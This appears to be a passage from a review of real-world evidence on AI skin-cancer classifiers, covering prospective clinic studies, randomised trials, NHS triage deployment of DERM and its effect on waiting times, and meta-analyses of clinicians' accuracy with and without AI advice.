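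Researchers can't let a doctor leave a suspected melanoma in place just because an unproven program classifies it as harmless. They usually either withhold the program's result from the doctor or have every suspicious lesion removed regardless. These precautions protect patients, but they prevent researchers from measuring how the program's advice affects care.

The images may also differ systematically from those the classifier learned from, for example because they come from another camera or a different group of patients. This is called domain shift. A classifier relies on whatever patterns separated the diagnoses in its training images, and some of those patterns may be missing or misleading in the new images. McNulty reports that Anriot and colleagues suspected domain shift when clinical photographs made PanDerm less accurate.

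An algorithm can score lower in a clinic because the lesions there are harder to diagnose, so a lower score does not prove domain shift. ADAE, the open-source algorithm that Heinlein and colleagues compared with German dermatologists, won the 2020 ISIC challenge with an AUC of 0.949. In New York its AUC was 0.857, about the same as the 0.854 it had scored on the challenge images with a biopsy result. The other challenge images presumably showed harmless-looking lesions, which are easy to rank below a melanoma. Almost all of the drop in AUC therefore came from the choice of lesions.

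A stronger sign of domain shift is a drop in performance at one clinic but not at others that choose lesions in the same way. Heinlein and colleagues found this at one of their eight hospitals, where ADAE's specificity was 33.3%, compared with 68.4% elsewhere, and its AUC was 0.775, compared with 0.921. Cameras were probably not the main cause, since ADAE's results did not differ significantly between camera setups. The patients at this hospital were somewhat older, their lesions were larger, and 10.6% of the lesions lacked pigment, compared with 2.1% elsewhere. Across the whole study, ADAE did worse with older patients and unpigmented lesions, and raised more false alarms on large lesions. The evidence is limited, however, because the hospital contributed only 27 lesions that were not melanomas. ADAE classified nine of these correctly and the dermatologists 16, so the lesions were hard for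 dermatologists too.

A threshold can also give different results in a new clinic. Heinlein and colleagues used one hospital's images to set a threshold at which ADAE would find at least 85% of melanomas. At the other seven hospitals it found 92.2%, presumably with more false alarms. In New York, by contrast, Marchetti and colleagues set a threshold in advance for a sensitivity of 95% and got 96.8%, with a specificity of 37.4%.

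### Algorithms tested alone

Researchers test an algorithm by comparing its answers with the true diagnoses. In the reader studies, clinicians using an accurate algorithm were not always accurate themselves, so researchers also have to compare clinicians' decisions with and without the algorithm's answers.

Menzies and colleagues tested two algorithms but did not study anyone using them. Specialists and novices (junior doctors and dermatology trainees) examined patients at referral centres in Australia and Austria, and researchers photographed the lesions with a phone and a simple optical attachment. According to the trial's entry in the Australian New Zealand Clinical Trials Registry (ANZCTR), the algorithms' results went back to the researchers, who compared them with the clinicians' decisions. One algorithm was new and chose among seven diagnoses, and the other came from the ISIC and had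 done well in a large online reader study.

On the 172 suspicious lesions, the new algorithm was about as accurate as the specialists (a difference of 1.2 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −6.9 to 9.2) and 21.5 points more accurate than the novices. The ISIC algorithm was 11.6 points less accurate than the specialists and 8.7 points more accurate than the novices. Menzies and colleagues call the ISIC algorithm's difference from the novices significant, but its confidence interval (−0.5 to 18.0) includes zero.

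The ISIC algorithm did especially badly on melanoma. Figures in the review by Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues and in another by Diao, Zhu and Tang (2026), *Artificial intelligence vs. dermoscopy for malignancy risk stratification of pigmented skin lesions*, imply that it recognised only nine of 55 melanomas. The new algorithm recognised 28 and the specialists 34. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues conclude from this trial that larger and more varied training collections improve results in the clinic. The ISIC algorithm mistook only about two of the 117 other lesions for melanoma, so a lower threshold would probably have caught more melanomas.

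The options for the 5,696 lesions on high-risk patients were dismissal, biopsy and three months of monitoring. Menzies and colleagues scored monitoring in two ways, as equivalent to dismissal and as equivalent to biopsy of a malignant lesion. The new algorithm's decisions were worse than the specialists' under both scorings, by 0.5 and 0.4 points respectively. They were 0.4 points worse than the novices' when monitoring counted as dismissal and 0.4 points better when it counted as biopsy.

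A difference of half a percentage point amounts to about 28 lesions among the 66 patients. Missed cancers barely affect accuracy, since a doctor who dismissed every lesion would have been right 99.7% of the time and missed all 18 cancers. Part of the gap between the algorithm and the specialists must therefore come from benign lesions. Harald Kittler, one of the researchers, explains in Technology Networks that the algorithm tends to recommend removing more benign lesions than experts would.

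Three other teams kept their algorithms from influencing care. *The use of noninvasive imaging techniques in the diagnosis of melanoma* (MacLellan, Price and colleagues, 2021) compared several instruments with a dermatologist at the bedside in a Canadian clinic. Heinlein and colleagues compared ADAE with the diagnoses hospital dermatologists had recorded. *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based decision support* (Papachristou, Söderholm and colleagues, 2024) tested a smartphone app at 36 Swedish primary care centres. The table gives each study's sensitivity for melanoma, followed by its specificity.

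| Study | Melanomas | Other lesions | Clinicians | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacLellan and colleagues | 59 | 150 | 96.6%, 32.2% | 88.1%, 78.8% |
| Menzies and colleagues, new algorithm | 55 | 117 | 61.8%, 85.5% | 50.9%, 94.0% |
| Menzies and colleagues, ISIC algorithm | 55 | 117 | 61.8%, 85.5% | 16.4%, 98.3% |
| Heinlein and colleagues | 653 | 918 | 73.4%, 82.8% | 92.2%, 67.3% |
| Papachristou and colleagues | 21 | 232 | – | 95.2%, 84.5% |

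The clinicians' specificity ranges from 32% to 86% partly because the researchers measured it differently. MacLellan and colleagues counted the dermatologist's decision to excise as a diagnosis of melanoma. Doctors excise many lesions that they think are probably harmless, so this scoring understates how well they recognise benign ones. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues found that the dermatologist's reported specificity did not match the table of results in MacLellan's study, and recalculated it as 29.3%. A remote dermatologist in MacLellan's study who judged only the images had a sensitivity of 84.5% and a specificity of 82.6%, close to the results of the algorithm, a commercial network called Moleanalyzer Pro.

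If the Canadian clinic had excised only the lesions the algorithm flagged, it would have spared about 70 patients a needless excision but missed five more melanomas, or about 14 needless excisions avoided for each additional melanoma missed. A 5% cutoff accepts 19 needless biopsies to avoid one missed melanoma, so by that standard 14 would be too few to justify the extra misses.

Heinlein and colleagues scored dermatologists on their diagnoses. The dermatologists gave 174 of the 653 melanomas another diagnosis, but they had found all 653 suspicious enough to remove. Their sensitivity of 73.4% therefore measures how often they correctly diagnosed melanomas, not how many patients went without treatment. The algorithm's higher sensitivity could not have led to the removal of any more melanomas in this group.

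The Swedish study is the only one of these done in primary care. According to AJMC (2024), 138 physicians used the app, Dermalyser, between May and December 2022 on lesions they suspected were melanoma. They photographed each lesion through a dermatoscope and received one of two messages. *Exploring the feasibility of an artificial intelligence based clinical decision support system* describes a prototype in which these were "Melanoma cannot be excluded" and "No signs of Melanoma". Patients had an excision or a referral to a dermatologist whatever the message.

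The app recognised 20 of the 21 melanomas, and the one it missed was at the earliest stage and not yet invasive, according to the oncology news site JNCCN 360. It also correctly classified about 196 of the 232 other lesions as not melanoma. These are good results, but the study included only 21 melanomas, so the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 77% to 99%.

The researchers also seem to have chosen the app's cutoff after seeing the results. When they counted only the 11 invasive melanomas as cancers, they reported a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 92.6%, up from 84.5%. With one fixed cutoff, the app would have cleared the same share of benign lesions whichever melanomas the researchers counted. Physicians have to work with one cutoff, so their results will probably be somewhat worse. Papachristou is also a co-founder of the app, according to the study's conflict-of-interest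 statement, as reproduced by ReachMD.

Magnus Falk, another of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2024) that the physicians weren't allowed to let the app influence them, "so we don't know what happens in practice". Linköping University (2024) announced a larger study in several countries that would compare using the app with not using it.

### Dermatologists tested with the algorithm

Winkler, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Diagnostic Performance of Dermatologists Cooperating With a Convolutional Neural Network*, did show doctors the algorithm's answer. Between October 2020 and October 2021, 22 dermatologists screened 188 patients at a university department in Heidelberg and a private practice. The procedure had four steps:

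1. The dermatologist examined the patient's skin by eye and with dermoscopy, and picked out suspicious melanocytic lesions.
2. For each lesion, the dermatologist gave a probability of malignancy from 0 to 1 and chose no action, follow-up or excision.
3. Moleanalyzer Pro, the network from the Canadian study, gave a dermoscopic image of the lesion its own score from 0 to 1.
4. The dermatologist saw the score and could revise both the probability and the decision.

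A probability or score of at least 0.5 counted as a diagnosis of melanoma. The dermatologists picked out 228 lesions, of which 38 were melanomas and 190 were nevi. The counts in the table are recalculated from the published percentages.

| Judge | Melanomas recognised | Nevi recognised | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists alone | 32 (84.2%) | 137 (72.1%) | 74.1% |
| Classifier alone | 31 (81.6%) | 169 (88.9%) | 87.7% |
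| Dermatologists with the score | 38 (100%) | 159 (83.7%) | 86.4% |

With the score, the dermatologists found every melanoma, although alone they had missed six and the classifier had missed seven. The classifier had presumably flagged all six that the dermatologists missed. If its errors were independent of theirs, there would be about a one in four chance that they missed none of the same melanomas, so the perfect result was probably partly luck. The 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity has a lower bound of 90.8%.

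The dermatologists also kept their own diagnosis on all seven melanomas that the classifier had scored as benign. In the 2019 German reader study, dermatologists switched from a right answer to the classifier's wrong one 39% of the time. At that rate, the chance of keeping all seven diagnoses would be about 3%. Doctors may be harder to mislead when they have a patient in front of them, or the classifier's scores for these melanomas may have been just below 0.5.

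The dermatologists also planned to excise fewer nevi after seeing the scores, 84 of the 190 instead of 104. Pathology reports exist for 125 lesions. If these include every melanoma, the other 87 are nevi. That is close to the revised figure, so the advice probably spared some patients an operation. Even with the scores, the dermatologists wanted to remove far more nevi (84) than they considered malignant (31), as a cautious doctor would.

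Healio's *Convolutional neural networks increase dermatologists’ diagnostic accuracy of skin cancer* (2023) reports the results by experience. Accuracy rose from 70.5% to 87.2% among dermatologists with less than two years of dermoscopy experience, and from 77.1% to 91.7% in the next group. Healio describes that group as having under five years, but the totals add up only if this means two to five. Among those with more than five years, accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.9%, or one more correct answer in 54. This group started almost 14 points below the classifier's overall accuracy, so it had room to improve and evidently made little use of the classifier's scores. But each group examined different patients, and the experienced doctors may have had harder cases.

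The study's limits make its results look better than they would be in ordinary practice. The researchers admitted only melanocytic lesions, for statistical reasons according to HCPLive's *Dermatologists Working with Convolutional Neural Networks Showed Improvement in Melanoma Identification*. This excluded seborrheic keratoses, 74% of which ADAE flagged in New York, compared with 45% of nevi. For lesions that nobody excised, the reference standard was follow-up or expert consensus, so a melanoma that everyone dismissed could have counted as a nevus. A melanoma that the dermatologist never noticed would not have entered the study.

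The 2026 review by Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues gives the assisted dermatologists' sensitivity as 91.9%, but it was 100%. A sensitivity of 91.9% is impossible with 38 melanomas, because finding 35 gives 92.1% and finding 34 gives 89.5%. The review's accuracy figure of 86.4% also fits a sensitivity of 100%, because it equals 197 correct diagnoses out of 228. Nevi account for 159 of the correct diagnoses, so the other 38 must be all the melanomas.

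Somebody probably entered the balanced accuracy in place of the sensitivity, since the average of the 100% sensitivity and 83.7% specificity is 91.85%. The mistake carried over into the review's balanced accuracy of 87.8%, which is the average of 91.9% and 83.7%. Diao and colleagues give the sensitivity as 100%, as the original paper does.

In PROVE-AI, Marchetti and colleagues also showed dermatologists the output of the ADAE algorithm, but every patient had the planned biopsy regardless. Before each biopsy, the dermatologist estimated the probability of melanoma. Within a minute of receiving a dermoscopic image, a web page showed ADAE's score on a scale beside the scores of known melanomas and benign lesions, along with a saliency map. The dermatologist then gave a new estimate and said what they would do if they could change the plan.

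The scores improved the dermatologists' ranking of lesions by risk. Their AUC rose from 0.780 to 0.816 (p = 0.042), about halfway to ADAE's 0.857. However, they also overestimated the risk by more. The average probability of melanoma they gave rose from 20% to 24%, when only 16% of the lesions were melanomas.

After seeing the scores, the dermatologists would have skipped the biopsy for 171 of the 508 lesions that were not melanomas and for four of the 95 melanomas. All four were invasive and came from one dermatologist's patients. ADAE had flagged three of them, but the dermatologist overrode it. Two other dermatologists would still have biopsied every lesion. Strictly following ADAE's threshold would have been slightly better, avoiding biopsies of 190 lesions that were not melanomas and missing three melanomas. Pham and colleagues reasonably point out that the effect of such a score depends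 on when clinicians accept or override it.

A dermatologist had already chosen every lesion in PROVE-AI for biopsy, so ADAE's scores could only reduce the number of biopsies. The study therefore could not show whether ADAE would help dermatologists find melanomas they would otherwise have left alone. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues excluded the study's results for dermatologists assisted by ADAE from their pooled analysis because, they said, only an AUC was available. However, Marchetti and colleagues do report the sensitivity (95.8%) and specificity (33.7%) of the revised biopsy decisions.

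The two studies that tested users had different results. By combining their judgment with the classifier's, the Heidelberg dermatologists found melanomas that they had missed on their own and others that the classifier had missed. The New York dermatologists did slightly worse than the algorithm they consulted. Neither study had a comparison group to rule out the effect of a second look. The dermatologists also knew they would see a score, which may have made their first judgments less careful. The prospective evidence is therefore much firmer on how accurate certain algorithms are with real patients than on how doctors use their advice.

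## Randomised trials and services in use

A randomised trial has the comparison group that the Heidelberg and New York studies lacked. Researchers randomly choose which patients' doctors get the AI's advice, then compare the results with those of doctors who worked without it.

### What a comparison group adds

In 2020, Kim, Na and colleagues had trainee doctors at two Korean hospitals diagnose 285 patients with suspicious lesions (*Augmenting the accuracy of trainee doctors in diagnosing skin lesions*, 2022). For 144 patients, the trainee then saw an algorithm's three suggested diagnoses and could revise the answer. For the other 141, the trainee only looked at the photographs again, so that the trial could measure how much a second look contributes.

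Kim's 2022 doctoral thesis, *Augmented Intelligence in Diagnosing Skin Lesions Suspected of Skin Neoplasms and Onychomycosis*, gives the full figures. The share of correct leading diagnoses rose from 46.5% to 58.3% with the algorithm and from 46.1% to 51.8% without it. About half of the 12-point gain may therefore have had nothing to do with AI, though without a control group all of it would have seemed to come from the algorithm. The split is uncertain because neither the control group's gain nor the final difference between the groups was statistically significant. The assignment was also not truly random. A patient's group depended on whether their ID number was odd or even, so staff could work it out in advance.

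Random assignment also lets researchers measure more outcomes. A doctor can excise a lesion only once, so in a before-and-after study the doctor can act on at most one of the two decisions. In a randomised trial, doctors in both groups can act on their decisions. Researchers can then count the biopsies in each group and follow the patients to find the cancers that doctors missed.

### Eight trainees in Seoul

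*The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, a review of work from 2003 to 2025, lists only one randomised trial of AI support for diagnosing skin tumours. Han and colleagues ran it at a large hospital in Seoul and published it as *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Diagnosis of Skin Neoplasms* (2022). Between November 2020 and September 2021 they recruited 603 consecutive adults with a lesion that the patient or a physician suspected was cancer, and analysed 576 of them. They randomly assigned each patient to be examined by a trainee with or without AI advice.

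The eight trainees were four first-year dermatology residents and four interns in their first year after qualifying. They took the history, examined the skin without dermoscopy and photographed the lesion. With AI, they uploaded up to three photographs to a convolutional network, which returned five possible diagnoses and a malignancy score. Its developers had last changed the network in September 2020. The reference standard was a biopsy for 524 patients and an experienced dermatologist's diagnosis for the other 52.

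| Trainees | Correct with AI | Correct without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 53.9% of 295 patients | 43.8% of 281 | +10.1 points |
| Interns | 54.7% of 150 | 30.7% of 138 | +24.0 points |
| Dermatology residents | About 53% of 145 | About 57% of 143 | About −4 points |

The residents' percentages are calculated from the other two rows. The overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.019), but all of it came from the interns, who reached roughly the residents' level. The residents' small loss was not significant. Easier patients don't explain the interns' gain, since Kim reports that the hospital's experienced dermatologists did slightly worse in the AI group (59.3% correct) than in the other (62.3%).

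Unlike in the earlier Korean study, the unaided trainees in this trial did not get a second look, so a few points of the interns' 24-point gain may come from reconsidering. A second look added about six points in the earlier study's control group. If it added as much here, most of the gain would remain.

The advice also lowered the trainees' accuracy by 12.2% when the network's three leading suggestions were all wrong, as they were for about 27% of patients. The trial had too few cancers to show whether the interns found more of them with AI. Kim's percentages imply that interns with AI listed a malignant diagnosis for 16 of 20 cancers, compared with 9 of 16 without it (p = 0.24).

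The small number of doctors also limits the trial. Among the eight trainees, the change in accuracy after seeing the advice ranged from a loss of 5.3 points to a gain of 41.4. The average gain of 12.4 points was not quite significant when Kim treated each trainee as one observation (p = 0.059). The p-value of 0.019 is based on 576 patients and is a weaker guide to how other trainees would respond. Experienced dermatologists also saw the patients and decided on biopsies, so the trial compared diagnoses, not the care that followed.

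### Trials with specialists and in primary care

In Australia, Felmingham, Pan and colleagues (2023) tested an AI aid with specialists in *Improving skin cancer management with ARTificial intelligence*. Felmingham, MacNamara and colleagues (2022) had published the plan in *Improving Skin cancer Management with ARTificial Intelligence (SMARTI)*. It was a pre–post trial, which compares how clinicians manage lesions before and after they get the aid. The design suits a working clinic because nobody has to withhold the tool from some patients. However, any other change between the two periods, such as a different mix of patients or growing experience among the doctors, counts as an effect of the AI.

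The Dutch app trial randomised about 19,000 members of the public, not doctors. According to the 2026 review, Lindsay and colleagues found that surveillance with AI and three-dimensional photographs of the whole body was clinically non-inferior, meaning no worse by more than a set margin. However, they estimated a zero probability that it would be cost-effective for a government payer at current costs.

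The largest trial of doctors is now under way in primary care. It tests Dermalyser, the Swedish app that found 20 of 21 melanomas in the earlier study by Papachristou and colleagues. According to Clinical Trials Finder's *Artificial Intelligent Decision Support for Skin Cancer Diagnostics in Primary Care*, Linköping University sponsors the trial, which began on 4 November 2025 and aims to enrol 3,000 participants at about 30 centres in Sweden, Germany, Scotland, the Netherlands and Australia. It is a cluster-randomised crossover trial, in which chance assigns whole centres instead of individual patients:

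1. In each country, half the centres start with the app and half with ordinary practice.
2. Doctors who have the app may use it if they think it will help, but they make the decision themselves.
3. Once 1,500 participants have joined, every centre switches to the other arrangement.
4. The researchers follow participants for up to five years and record tumour diagnoses, illness and deaths from skin cancer.

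Assigning whole centres, rather than individual patients, keeps doctors from using the app with one patient and then applying what they learned from it to a control patient. Each centre switches between using the app and working without it, so it serves as its own comparison. Doctors at centres that start with the app may still apply some of its lessons in the second phase.

Syfrah reproduces a registry record, last updated in January 2026, that lists eight centres as recruiting, all in Sweden. The researchers expected to finish collecting the main outcome in May 2027 and the follow-up in December 2031. The main outcome is the number of skin cancers that doctors excise or refer, as a percentage of all lesions in the study. Doctors know whether they have the app when they enrol a patient, and if having it encourages them to enrol more trivial spots, the percentage will fall even if they find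 just as many cancers.

The trial may also be too small to show that the app finds more cancers. If each participant has one lesion, and doctors without the app excise or refer 120 cancers among 1,500 lesions (8%), the app would have to raise this to about 165 (11%) for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, and higher still if results vary between centres. But if the doctors already catch 83% of cancers, as the physicians in DermaSensor's main study did, the 1,500 lesions contain only about 145 cancers, so even an app that caught every one would fall short of 165.

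The trial has a better chance of showing whether the app reduces unnecessary excisions and referrals, because benign lesions are far more common than cancers. The long follow-up should reveal cancers that doctors dismissed in either phase. The trial excludes people with the darkest skin (Fitzpatrick types V and VI).

*Implementation AI to detect melanoma in primary care*, a project page from the Swedish innovation agency Vinnova, reports that three regions are already using Dermalyser in clinical practice during an evaluation, before the trial's results are available. One of them is Östergötland, which has seven of the trial's eight recruiting centres. If doctors there can also use the app outside the trial, it will be harder to keep the control phase free of it.

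### DERM in British hospitals

DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), from the London company Skin Analytics, is already in routine use in the National Health Service (NHS). Digital Health's *Bradford Teaching Hospitals uses AI to detect skin cancer faster* (2026) reports that 25 NHS trusts (the organisations that run hospitals) use it. They use it for patients whom GPs have referred urgently for suspected skin cancer.

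*Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) describes the service at trusts in Birmingham and West Suffolk. A photographer or healthcare assistant takes dermoscopic pictures with a phone. DERM gives each lesion the most dangerous label whose threshold it crosses, even if a harmless diagnosis is more likely. If it labels all of a patient's lesions benign, it marks the patient for discharge, and a dermatologist working with the company checks the case within 48 hours. Hospital dermatologists review all other patients remotely.

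Between July 2021 and October 2022 the two services saw 14,500 patients. Of 1,150 confirmed cancers, DERM labelled 1,117 (97%) as cancer. The company replaced the software with a new version in April 2022. In Birmingham, specificity for lesions that needed no referral then rose from 49.4% to 73.4%, while sensitivity for all lesions that needed referral, including precancers, fell from 93.4% to 87.4%. Specificity and sensitivity changed similarly in West Suffolk. The new version still referred every confirmed cancer, so the extra misses were precancers and atypical moles. Many services would accept these misses in exchange for far fewer false alarms.

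These figures probably overstate DERM's accuracy somewhat. Staff of Skin Analytics co-wrote the study, and the figures leave out lesions without a final diagnosis. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) criticised the analysis in a commentary with the same title. Thomas and colleagues replied in *Response*, conceding that the criticism was partly correct about attrition bias, the distortion that can arise when cases drop out, but arguing that it did not substantially undermine the results. As in Heidelberg, a cancer that everyone missed would count as benign unless the patient came back.

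Thomas and colleagues argue that the evidence is strong enough to drop the dermatologist's check. The reviewers overturned 1,317 of DERM's 3,344 proposed discharges, and hospital doctors found 12 cancers among those cases, or about one for every 110 patients sent on. All 12 were in cases that DERM's older version had assessed.

A later audit by hospital dermatologists supports keeping the check. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) examined the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at a hospital group in north-west England, starting in November 2024. Dermatologists reviewed 311 cases in which DERM had given a diagnosis, discharged 231 and sent 80 to the clinic. Four of those 80 had cancers that DERM had classed as benign: three basal cell carcinomas and one squamous cell carcinoma, which is more likely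 to spread.

DERM also named the exact diagnosis less often than the clinic's dermatologists did, for 28.6% of 318 biopsied lesions compared with 61.6%. Its cautious labelling explains much of this gap. Earnshaw and colleagues worry that such labels could sway the dermatologist who sees the patient next, and suggest replacing them with "malignant", "premalignant" or "benign".

### Why waiting times can stay the same

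Under England's Faster Diagnosis Standard, the NHS aims to diagnose or rule out cancer within 28 days of an urgent referral for 75% of patients. *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times* (Carson, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used public data from 24 trusts that had introduced AI triage to compare the trend in waits before and after the change, a method called an interrupted time series. It found no consistent overall improvement in the share of patients who waited more than 28 days, with waits improving at some trusts and worsening at others.

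One reason is that even an accurate program removes only a minority of patients from the queue. The table covers the newer version of DERM in Birmingham.

| Stage | Share |
|---|---|
| Lesions needing no referral that DERM labelled benign | 73% |
| All lesions that DERM labelled benign | 55% |
| Assessed patients whom DERM marked for discharge | 41% |
| Assessed patients discharged after the dermatologist's check | 25% |

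The share shrinks because some lesions do need a referral, a patient can be discharged only if DERM has assessed every lesion and labelled it benign, and reviewers overturned two in five discharges. DERM also can't assess some patients, such as those with a lesion on the sole or under a nail. Across both trusts and both versions, reviewers upheld discharges for about 14% of all patients seen. Each of these discharges still took a dermatologist's time, though less than a clinic visit.

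The patients who leave early are also unlikely to be those who wait longest. Gunn and Lowes (2025) point out in *Just half of urgently referred cancer patients are being diagnosed on time* that, across all types of cancer, hospitals have met the 75% target in almost every month since the start of 2024, yet only about half of the people who turned out to have cancer were diagnosed on time. Patients with cancer usually need a biopsy and a pathology report, and triage does not speed up either.

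In an invented example, 250 of 1,000 referred patients wait more than 28 days for a diagnosis: 150 of the 300 who need a biopsy and 100 of the 700 who don't. If AI triage promptly discharges 140 of the 700, it prevents about 20 late diagnoses and cuts the late share from 25% to 23%. A busy month or a doctor on leave could easily hide a change of that size.

The effect would be larger if dermatologists used the freed appointments to see the remaining patients sooner, but rising referrals may fill them first. Thomas and colleagues cite a rise in urgent skin cancer referrals from 159,430 in 2009/10 to 506,456 in 2019/20, or about 12% a year. At that rate, referral growth would cancel a 14% cut in patients in about 16 months. Almost a quarter of consultant dermatologist posts are also unfilled, according to *Community-Based Teledermatology for Urgent Suspected Skin Cancer*.

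A randomised trial in lung cancer found the same bottleneck. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, reports that AI flagged abnormal chest X-rays at five NHS trusts so that radiologists could read them first. The median time to a radiologist's report fell from 47 to 34 hours, but patients did not get a cancer diagnosis significantly sooner.

Single hospitals can still report large improvements. HT World's *Digital imaging cuts skin cancer wait times* (2025) describes a service in Nottinghamshire that cut waits for a diagnosis from weeks to days. The hospital introduced the AI together with rapid photography and remote assessment by dermatologists, so the AI may have contributed little. Differences in such local arrangements could also explain why results varied so much among Carson's 24 trusts.

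Triage might bring improvements that the 28-day measure doesn't capture, such as fewer clinic visits, which would benefit patients and dermatologists even if waits stayed the same. But Thomas and colleagues had no reliable figures for biopsies, discharges or most cancers from before DERM was introduced, so they could not tell whether any of these had changed. Trusts that have not yet adopted such a system could record these figures first and then start in a random order, which would give researchers a randomised comparison at little extra cost.

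## Meta-analyses of clinicians with and without AI

Randomised trials of AI advice are still few, and most of the reader studies were small. Combining such studies in a meta-analysis gives a more precise estimate than any single study and shows how much their results vary. For skin cancer, the main question is how much AI advice changes clinicians' sensitivity and specificity on average.

### How researchers pool sensitivity and specificity

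Each study contributes one sensitivity and one specificity. Simply averaging these percentages can mislead, as two invented studies show.

| Study | Sensitivity | Specificity | Diagnostic odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 13.5 |
| B | 60% | 90% | 13.5 |
| Plain average of A and B | 75% | 75% | 9.0 |
| Average of logits | 78.6% | 78.6% | 13.5 |

The diagnostic odds ratio is the odds of flagging a cancer divided by the odds of flagging a benign lesion. In study A these odds are 9 (90 to 10) and 0.67 (40 to 60), so the ratio is 13.5. Study B has the same ratio, so its readers could tell cancers from benign lesions equally well, though they were less ready to call a lesion cancer. The plain average of the two studies makes the readers look worse than either group was.

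Meta-analysts therefore usually average the logits, the natural logarithms of the odds:

1. They convert each percentage *p* into ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). A sensitivity of 90% becomes 2.20, and 60% becomes 0.41.
2. They average the results, giving more weight to precise studies. In a random-effects model, a study's weight is 1 divided by the sum of its own sampling variance and the variance between studies, so large studies count for more but don't swamp the rest.
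3. They convert the average back. The mean of 2.20 and 0.41 is 1.30, which corresponds to 78.6%.

A score of 100% has an infinite logit, so when any of the four counts (cancers found, cancers missed, benign lesions cleared and benign lesions flagged) is zero, Diao and colleagues add 0.5 to each. Recognising 38 of 38 melanomas would then count as 38.5 of 39, or 98.7%.

A bivariate model estimates sensitivity and specificity jointly, including how they vary together across studies. Readers also need to consider the two together, because if sensitivity rises while specificity falls, as in DermaSensor's reader studies, the advice may mainly have made doctors more cautious.

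### The pooled gain from AI advice

The main meta-analysis of clinicians assisted by AI is by Krakowski and colleagues (2024). They searched for studies published between January 2017 and November 2022 that compared clinicians' accuracy with and without AI based on deep learning. They found 12 studies with 67,700 diagnoses in total, and ten had enough data to pool. These included the 2020 studies by Tschandl, Han and Maron and their colleagues, and both Korean trials with trainees.

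| Pooled estimate (95% confidence interval) | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 74.8% (68.6 to 80.1) | 81.1% (74.4 to 86.5) |
| Specificity | 81.5% (73.9 to 87.3) | 86.1% (79.2 to 90.9) |

Sensitivity and specificity both rose, so clinicians did not simply become more willing to call lesions cancer. The diagnostic odds ratio, calculated from the table, rose from about 13 to about 27.

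The overlap between the confidence intervals does not mean the gain is due to chance. In nine of the 12 studies, the same readers diagnosed the same cases without AI and then with it, which makes the comparison more precise than the intervals suggest. Krakowski and colleagues estimated the two conditions separately because their software could not account for this pairing.

Pooling reader studies can also make results look more certain than they are. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a 2026 meta-analysis of lung scans, states that its confidence intervals are probably too narrow because many readers judged the same cases. Suppose 100 readers each diagnose the same 20 melanomas. If the correlation between answers about the same melanoma is 0.3, their 2,000 answers carry only as much information as about 65 independent ones. For a sensitivity of 80%,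 the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, not the 2 points expected if all the answers were independent. A random-effects model partly corrects for this because it counts the extra scatter as variation between studies.

Krakowski and colleagues found gains at every level of experience. Dermatologists were the most accurate and gained the least. Non-dermatologists (primary care providers, nurse practitioners and medical students) gained about 13 percentage points in sensitivity and 11 in specificity. Individual reader studies show the same pattern. No subgroup contained more than seven studies, so the size of these gains is uncertain.

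AI significantly improved both sensitivity and specificity when readers chose the most likely diagnosis, but sensitivity alone when they judged only whether a lesion was malignant. In the second group of studies, some of the benefit may have come from readers calling more lesions malignant.

The studies differed considerably, and clinicians' sensitivity varied more from study to study when they used AI than when they didn't, as expected given that the classifiers differed as well as the clinicians. The pooled figures are averages across these settings, and the confidence intervals reflect only the uncertainty about those averages, so a new clinic's results could easily fall outside them.

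### What the gain means for 1,000 lesions

The table applies the pooled figures to 1,000 lesions, of which 50 (5%) are cancers. For comparison, it also applies the results of Maron, Brinker and colleagues, in which dermatologists gained 15 points in sensitivity but only about 2 in specificity (from 70.6% to 72.4%).

| Results applied | Cancers found without AI | Cancers found with AI | False alarms without AI | False alarms with AI |
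|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pooled studies | 37 | 41 | 176 | 132 |
| Maron and colleagues alone | 30 | 37 | 279 | 262 |

By the pooled figures, clinicians with AI advice find about three more cancers (40.6 instead of 37.4) and raise 44 fewer false alarms. The share of their alarms that are cancers rises from 18% to 23%. By the German study's figures, they find about eight more cancers but raise only 17 fewer false alarms.

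The benefit of AI also depends on how common cancer is among the lesions. If only 1% were cancers, the pooled figures imply that clinicians using AI would find less than one extra cancer per 1,000 lesions and raise about 46 fewer false alarms.

The conversion assumes that clinicians would be as accurate in practice as they were in the studies and would respond to the advice in the same way. These assumptions may not hold, because only four of the 12 studies took place in clinics, and three of those were in the pooled analysis. Doctors who see the patient in person may be more accurate without AI and gain less from it. If the gain in practice were half as large, clinicians using AI would find one or two more cancers and avoid 22 false alarms per 1,000 lesions.

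A false alarm in this calculation is also a wrong diagnosis, whether or not it leads to an operation, so 44 fewer false alarms would not necessarily mean 44 fewer excisions.

### Pooled results from clinics

Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues excluded reader studies and pooled 11 prospective studies of melanoma diagnosis with dermoscopy. Nine reported results for dermatologists and five for AI. Only the Heidelberg study, *Assessment of Diagnostic Performance of Dermatologists Cooperating With a Convolutional Neural Network*, reported results for dermatologists using AI. Diao and colleagues, who searched up to January 2026, also had only this set of results for assisted clinicians. The prospective meta-analyses therefore mainly compare dermatologists with algorithms, and provide almost no evidence on how much clinicians gain from AI advice.

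| Pooled analysis | Dermatologists' sensitivity, specificity | AI's sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues | 78.6%, 75.3% | 80.9%, 75.6% |
| Diao and colleagues, all results | 77.3%, 79.3% | 75.7%, 85.9% |
| Diao and colleagues, one result per study | 87.9%, 77.9% | 85.5%, 73.1% |

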